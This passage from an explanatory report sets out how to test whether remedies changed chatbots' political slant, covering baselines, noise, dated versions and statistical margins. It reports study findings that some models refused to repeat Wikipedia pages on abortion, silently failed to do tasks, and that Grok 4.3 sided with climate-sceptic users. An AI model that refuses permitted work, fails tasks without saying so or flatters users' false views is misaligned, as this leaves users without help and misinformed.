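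American policy doesn't entirely pass this check either. CAISI's score measures agreement with Beijing's narratives but not with Washington's, so a model could score perfectly while repeating American propaganda. *GT investigates* (Gao and Huang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that American politicians and media deliberately tie Chinese models to security and ideology. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, and its complaint doesn't make Qwen's answers about Tiananmen any more accurate. But a government that wants foreigners to trust its tests could also test models for agreement with its own talking points.

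Another test is whether a state's action makes a chatbot's answers more accurate. In the French case, a well-documented fact replaced a falsehood, whereas China's rules produce false answers about people such as Liu Xiaobo. When a question depends on values, such as whether it is fair to call a leader a fascist, a state can reasonably ask that a chatbot treat comparable leaders alike, but not that it give the answer the state prefers.

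Developers will still face laws that they consider unjust in countries where they want to do business. The Oversight Board points out that social media companies often block a post only in the country that forbids it. Doing the same with AI answers would keep Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy from affecting somebody in Australia. Developers of open-weight models can't limit a restriction this way, because they don't control where people run the copies. The Board also wants AI developers to publish government requests and tell users when a law has shaped an answer.

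## Testing whether a remedy changed the model

To find out whether a remedy changed a model's answers, someone has to run the same test before and after the remedy and rule out other causes of any difference. Hardly anyone has done all of this, partly because people tend to start testing after the argument has begun. If developers published government requests, as the Oversight Board wants, outsiders would learn what governments asked for, but not whether the model's answers changed.

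### Saving a baseline

A tester who doesn't measure a model before the remedy can't make that measurement later. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers can't learn how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. Developers also retire old models. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Joan Timoneda could compare two releases of Grok only because he had kept his conversations with the older one, which nobody can query any more.

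The tester should choose the questions, the grader and the settings before the remedy takes effect, keep them the same afterward, and include more questions than the ones that prompted the complaint. An answer that went viral was probably unusually bad, so the next answer to the same question will often be better even if nobody changed the model.

Saving the full answers, not just their scores, is also worthwhile because scores depend on the grader. When Phan and colleagues had four AI models grade the same answers from GPT-5.5 for consistent tone, the score ranged from 26.8 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge to 41.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who changed graders between the two tests could mistake that gap for a large improvement. The safest method is to shuffle the old and new answers together, unlabeled, and have one grader score them all.

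A chatbot's memory of its user can also interfere with the test. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. In preliminary results, memory moved the answers slightly toward the user's own party. It added only about 0.1 points, on a seven-point scale, to the usual difference between two answers. But a remedy's effect may also be small, so memory should be off in the tests before and after the remedy. The tester should also keep the language the same or use several. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, note that studies of drift typically assume the language makes no difference.

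### How much an unchanged model varies

An unchanged model still gives some different answers from one test to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of OpenAI's models from 2023 in which answers from the same version differed 2.8 percent and 7.0 percent of the time. At those rates, between 6 and 14 answers in a 200-question test would change without any remedy. Testers can measure this variation by running the test twice before the remedy.

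Vasilyev, who spent a month asking chatbots to score presidential actions, measured the noise in more detail. On his scale from −5 to +5, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because he shuffled the list of actions each day. After that, most of the chatbots drifted slowly. A chatbot's answers 25 days apart usually differed less than the answers of two companies' chatbots on the same day.

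Sudden changes are a greater danger to a before-and-after test. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave Vasilyev a knowledge cutoff of August rather than January. Its comments on those days were about 16 percent longer, and it gave a score of zero about twice as often. He suspects that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. If so, an "after" test run on one of those days would have measured a system that was no longer in use by the end of the month. Each test should therefore run over a week or two.

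When a jump appears in the results, repeating the question is an easy way to check it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics and recorded the refusals. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusals on the abortion pages rose from zero to 20 percent, which was only two pages. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose to 30 percent the following week. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 four of the prompts 100 times each.

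| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular test | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88, and it avoided the task the other 12 times |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (the control) | Not refused | 0 |

The jump was probably real, since the control page caused no problems. But the regular test, which made only one request, had missed that GPT-4.1 usually refused the page on anti-abortion movements. The cause is unknown. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but Metaxa, who helped build the monitoring system, accepts that such data can't prove a causal link.

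### Dated versions and comparison models

Software companies often access a model through a general name, which the model's developer can point to a newer version without telling them. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing only versions with a date in their name.

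Even a dated version of a model may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a non-political experiment on the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024. A strong effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. This is only one case, and outsiders can't confirm the explanation, but as a precaution the tester should run the old version again alongside the new one. If the old version's answers no longer match the saved baseline, something other than the new release has changed. With an open-weight model, the tester can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

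The tester also needs models that the remedy didn't target, because every model's answers may shift when the news changes or when developers adopt the same training methods. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used some of its questions as a similar control. This near-daily study asked models more than 12,000 questions, including some whose answers should have depended on campaign news and others whose answers should have stayed the same. When the answers that should have been stable changed, the most likely cause was a change to the model. The study found gradual drifts and abrupt shifts, often mild but persistent, and some of the shifts matched no announced update.

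### A worked example

Suppose a regulator gets a developer to promise that its model will be less slanted. A tester asks the model 200 political questions before the promise and 200 after it, does the same with another company's model, and counts the one-sided answers.

| One-sided answers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted model | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Comparison model | 55% | 48% | −7 points |

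The best estimate of the remedy's effect is 15 − 7 = 8 points, because the comparison model improved by 7 points without any promise. The developer could still truthfully announce that one-sided answers had fallen by a quarter.

That could easily be chance. If the tester draws a fresh sample of questions each time, every percentage *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/200, and the four variances add up:

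(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 200 = 0.00492

The square root is 0.070. Multiplying it by 1.96, the usual factor for 95 percent confidence, gives a margin of about 14 points. The data are compatible with anything from a 22-point reduction to a 6-point increase, so the remedy's effect is unproven. To reduce the margin to 8 points with fresh samples, the tester would need nearly 600 questions in each test.

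It is cheaper to ask the same 200 questions every time. Some questions draw one-sided answers from almost any model, and comparing each question with itself removes that source of variation. Let *a* be the share of questions on which a model went from a one-sided answer to a balanced one, and *b* the share on which it went the other way. The fall in one-sided answers is *a* − *b*, and its variance is

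[*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²] / 200

The margin now depends on how many answers flipped in each direction. Both columns below produce exactly the percentages in the example.

| | Many answers flip | Few answers flip |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted model: questions improved / worsened | 40 / 10 | 34 / 4 |
| Comparison model: questions improved / worsened | 24 / 10 | 17 / 3 |
| Estimated effect | 8 points | 8 points |
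| Margin | 8.7 points | 7.1 points |

If many answers flip, the effect falls just short of statistical significance. If few do, the range is about 1 to 15 points, which excludes zero. A tester can reduce the effect of random flips by asking each question ten times and recording the share of one-sided answers. The calculation treats the two models' changes as unrelated. If the same questions improved in both models, subtracting one model's change from the other's on each question would narrow the margin of error further.

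The tester should also name the main comparison in advance. A tester who searches 12 unrelated topics for an effect has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the remedy did nothing.

Asking more questions does not fix a bad comparison model. Subtracting the comparison model's improvement assumes that both models would have improved equally without the promise, and that the promise did not affect the comparison model. But a company that sees its rival in trouble with a regulator may quietly improve its own model, and subtracting that improvement would understate the remedy's effect.

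### Improvements that aren't corrections

If one-sided answers have really become less common, the tester still has to find out what replaced them, and can recheck the saved answers for refusals, hedging, factual errors and a slant in the opposite direction.

Phan and colleagues gave each successive release the same 1,000 pairs of requests, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Some of their scores are below, and they show why one number isn't enough.

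| Release | Consistent tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 52.4% |
| o3 | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Grok 3 | 30.4% | 78.5% |
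| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

This test gives some outside support to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less biased than GPT-4o and o3. GPT-5's tone was more consistent than either model's, and it was about as helpful as o3. But GPT-5.1's tone was less consistent than o3's, GPT-5.2 was also far less helpful, and GPT-5.5 recovered only part of the loss. Small differences between releases mean little, because the judge was an OpenAI model and the requests cover only 50 pairs of subjects, but a fall of more than ten points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is hard to dismiss.

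Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the most consistent tone of any commercial release that Phan and colleagues tested, but it was also the least helpful. Its consistency seems more likely to reflect hedging on everything than less bias, but a tester who looked only at tone would conclude that Claude has become more biased since then. Nextgov's commentary *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) credits Claude with "significant strides" toward neutrality. Scores for both consistency and helpfulness rose between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, which fits that claim, at least on this test.

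Hedging can also be mistaken for a move to the right. Most models are left of centre, so if a model becomes vaguer about everything, its average score moves toward the middle. Vasilyev found that in the week Claude Opus 5 became more neutral, its scores moved toward zero for all four administrations he asked about, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared about twice as often in its comments. A test of bias against Donald Trump would have shown an improvement that week, though Claude had only become less definite about all four administrations.

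Dai and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to do as asked without saying so. The refusal rates in their study leave these cases out, and a grader who searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss them.

A test that reveals nothing about the user's politics can miss errors that appear only with certain users. When Timoneda asked Grok 4.3 about climate change without revealing any politics, its answers averaged 9.64 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. With strongly sceptical users the average fell to 6.78, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

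### What the studies over time found

The studies that have followed models over time mostly find that the models have moved slightly to the right but remain left of centre. None of these studies has both a baseline from before a remedy and a suitable comparison model.

One of the earliest tests comes from Peking University. According to Desmarais's *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, researchers put the Political Compass questions to each of several ChatGPT models more than 3,000 times. The answers moved significantly to the right but stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* names the versions, whose labels date them to June and November 2023. The shift therefore came well before President Trump returned to office and issued his 2025 order on federal purchases. The models may also have seemed to move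 right only because their answers became less consistent, since random answers score as centrist on the Political Compass.

Aksoy and colleagues cover a longer period, with 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The newer models appeared less left-leaning but still showed biases and imitated progressive personality profiles. All four models come from OpenAI, so the study can't show whether other companies' models shifted the same way. GPT-5.2 was also much less helpful than GPT-5 in Phan and colleagues' test, so some of the shift may have been hedging.

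Nogueira and colleagues' 36-week study, *Changing Tunes*, asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 topics, drawn from real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral, with a small drift to the right that varied by topic and model. They also hedged more over time, so part of the drift could be vagueness. Asking every week is a great strength because it showed that shifts often coincided with new releases. But all three companies faced the same pressure from Washington, so none can serve as the untargeted comparison.

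Brookings came closest to testing the effect of that pressure. It compared chatbots' answers in 2025 with Rozado's 2024 results and found little change in mainstream chatbots other than Grok. Its researchers copied Rozado's wording, opened a new chat for each question, and pressed a chatbot up to five times if it refused. A test of about 80 quiz questions would probably miss a drift as small as the one *Changing Tunes* found, so the two results don't contradict each other. The comparison is useful because it has a 2024 baseline. The Washington Post ran its 2026 test only after the order, so that test has no such baseline.

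Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July shows that an average can hide how much a model has changed. His scripted users asked about abortion in 50 conversations for each political identity. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with refusals counted as 5, the average answer barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72.

The answers that took a position changed greatly between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Grok 3's answers matched the views of users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3's answers still matched conservatives' views, averaging 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones. Its answers to liberals, however, averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, so the model now had a conservative slant. It also answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had.

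Some of these averages are based on very few answers, since Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. Timoneda also used a single AI judge to score both sets of answers, and he hadn't planned the comparison when he collected the first set. He says the data show that Grok changed but not why, though the direction of the change matches Elon Musk's public statements. Phan and colleagues, using a different test, also found Grok 4.3 less even-handed in tone than Grok 3.

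### Rival explanations

Any fall in slant since July 2025 has at least four possible causes besides the remedy that somebody wants to credit.

A new release is the most obvious alternative explanation for a change in a model's political answers. It combines many changes, most of them aimed at coding, speed or safety, and any of these could affect political answers by accident. *Changing Tunes* gives good reason to take this explanation seriously. OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, on 7 August 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, which left hardly any time for the order to affect its training. OpenAI built its later releases with the order in force, yet Phan and colleagues found their tone less consistent than GPT-5's.

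The Peking researchers first suggest that changed training data may explain the shift they found. Developers sometimes train models on other chatbots' answers, so balanced answers could spread from one company to another even if the second faced no pressure. The researchers also suggest that ChatGPT adapts to its users. But a dated version shouldn't learn between tests, so users' feedback could only have an effect if it was used to train a later version. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* quotes the researchers acknowledging that they couldn't isolate every outside influence.

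A company might also make its model more even-handed without any remedy, because it wants customers in both parties and doesn't want to annoy half of them. Anthropic says it began training for even-handedness well before the order.

Anticipation causes the opposite problem, because it can hide a real effect. The Spokesman-Review reports that top Republicans had campaigned for changes to chatbots since the controversy over Gemini's pictures in early 2024. If developers responded before July 2025, a baseline from June 2025 would already include part of the response, and a before-and-after test would understate what the pressure achieved. A baseline from 2023 would avoid this, but many more model releases would separate it from the present.

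The Peking result most directly weakens the case that the order changed the models. If ChatGPT was already moving right in 2023, more movement after 2025 may only continue the earlier trend. To credit the order, a researcher would have to show that the drift sped up after July 2025, especially in models whose developers wanted federal contracts.

There are ways to separate these causes.

- **Compare topics within a model.** If answers about diversity programmes, the order's example of dogma, changed while answers about farm subsidies didn't, the order would be a more plausible cause than a general change in training.
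- **Try dates on which nothing happened.** If gaps of 8 points between two models often open up in ordinary months, a gap of 8 points after a lawsuit is unremarkable.
- **Compare two versions on the same day.** If a vendor adds a neutral system prompt for government users only, asking both versions the same questions measures the effect of that prompt without any baseline.
- **Train the model twice.** A developer could leave its even-handedness training out of one copy. That would show what the training does, and the company's records might show why it added the training.

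Outsiders can do the first two with saved answers. The other two need access that only an agency or the developer can give.

### Whether anyone has isolated a remedy's effect

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to isolate the effect of any outside remedy on a chatbot's political slant. The closest evidence varies considerably in quality.

| Remedy | Nearest evidence | Why it doesn't isolate the effect |
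|---|---|---|
| Defamation suit | Meta's statement about "tremendous strides" after it settled with Robby Starbuck | Neither side published scores from before and after |
| Consumer-protection law | None, as the FTC's policy is still a proposal | There is no enforcement to study |
| Purchasing condition | Brookings' comparison of 2025 with 2024 | It covers all the pressure from Washington at once |
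| Public criticism | The New York Times' test of Grok under its old system prompts | It isolates the effect of xAI's edits, not of the criticism behind them |
| Competition | Experiments on which chatbots people choose | They measure users, not how developers respond |
| Disclosure and audits | The retest after Gender Shades | It concerned face analysis, and nobody had tested the comparison companies in the first round |
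| Action across borders | Grok's continued criticism of Turkey's authorities after a court order | There is no matching test from before the order |

The New York Times' test of Grok is the strongest of these. But xAI might have edited the prompts even without the complaints, since Musk had his own reasons for the changes.

The lack of a study isn't evidence that the remedies failed. As the worked example shows, an ordinary 200-question test could easily miss an 8-point effect, which would be large enough to matter to users.

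The General Services Administration's new AI clause, a purchasing condition, may offer the next good opportunity to test a remedy. Companies already in the agency's catalogue may still have a few weeks to accept it. A tester could save answers from those companies' models now, along with answers from Mistral's and Alibaba's models, and repeat the test in the spring. The clause is weak, so any effect may be small. The companies have known the final text since October, so a baseline saved today might miss some changes they have already made.
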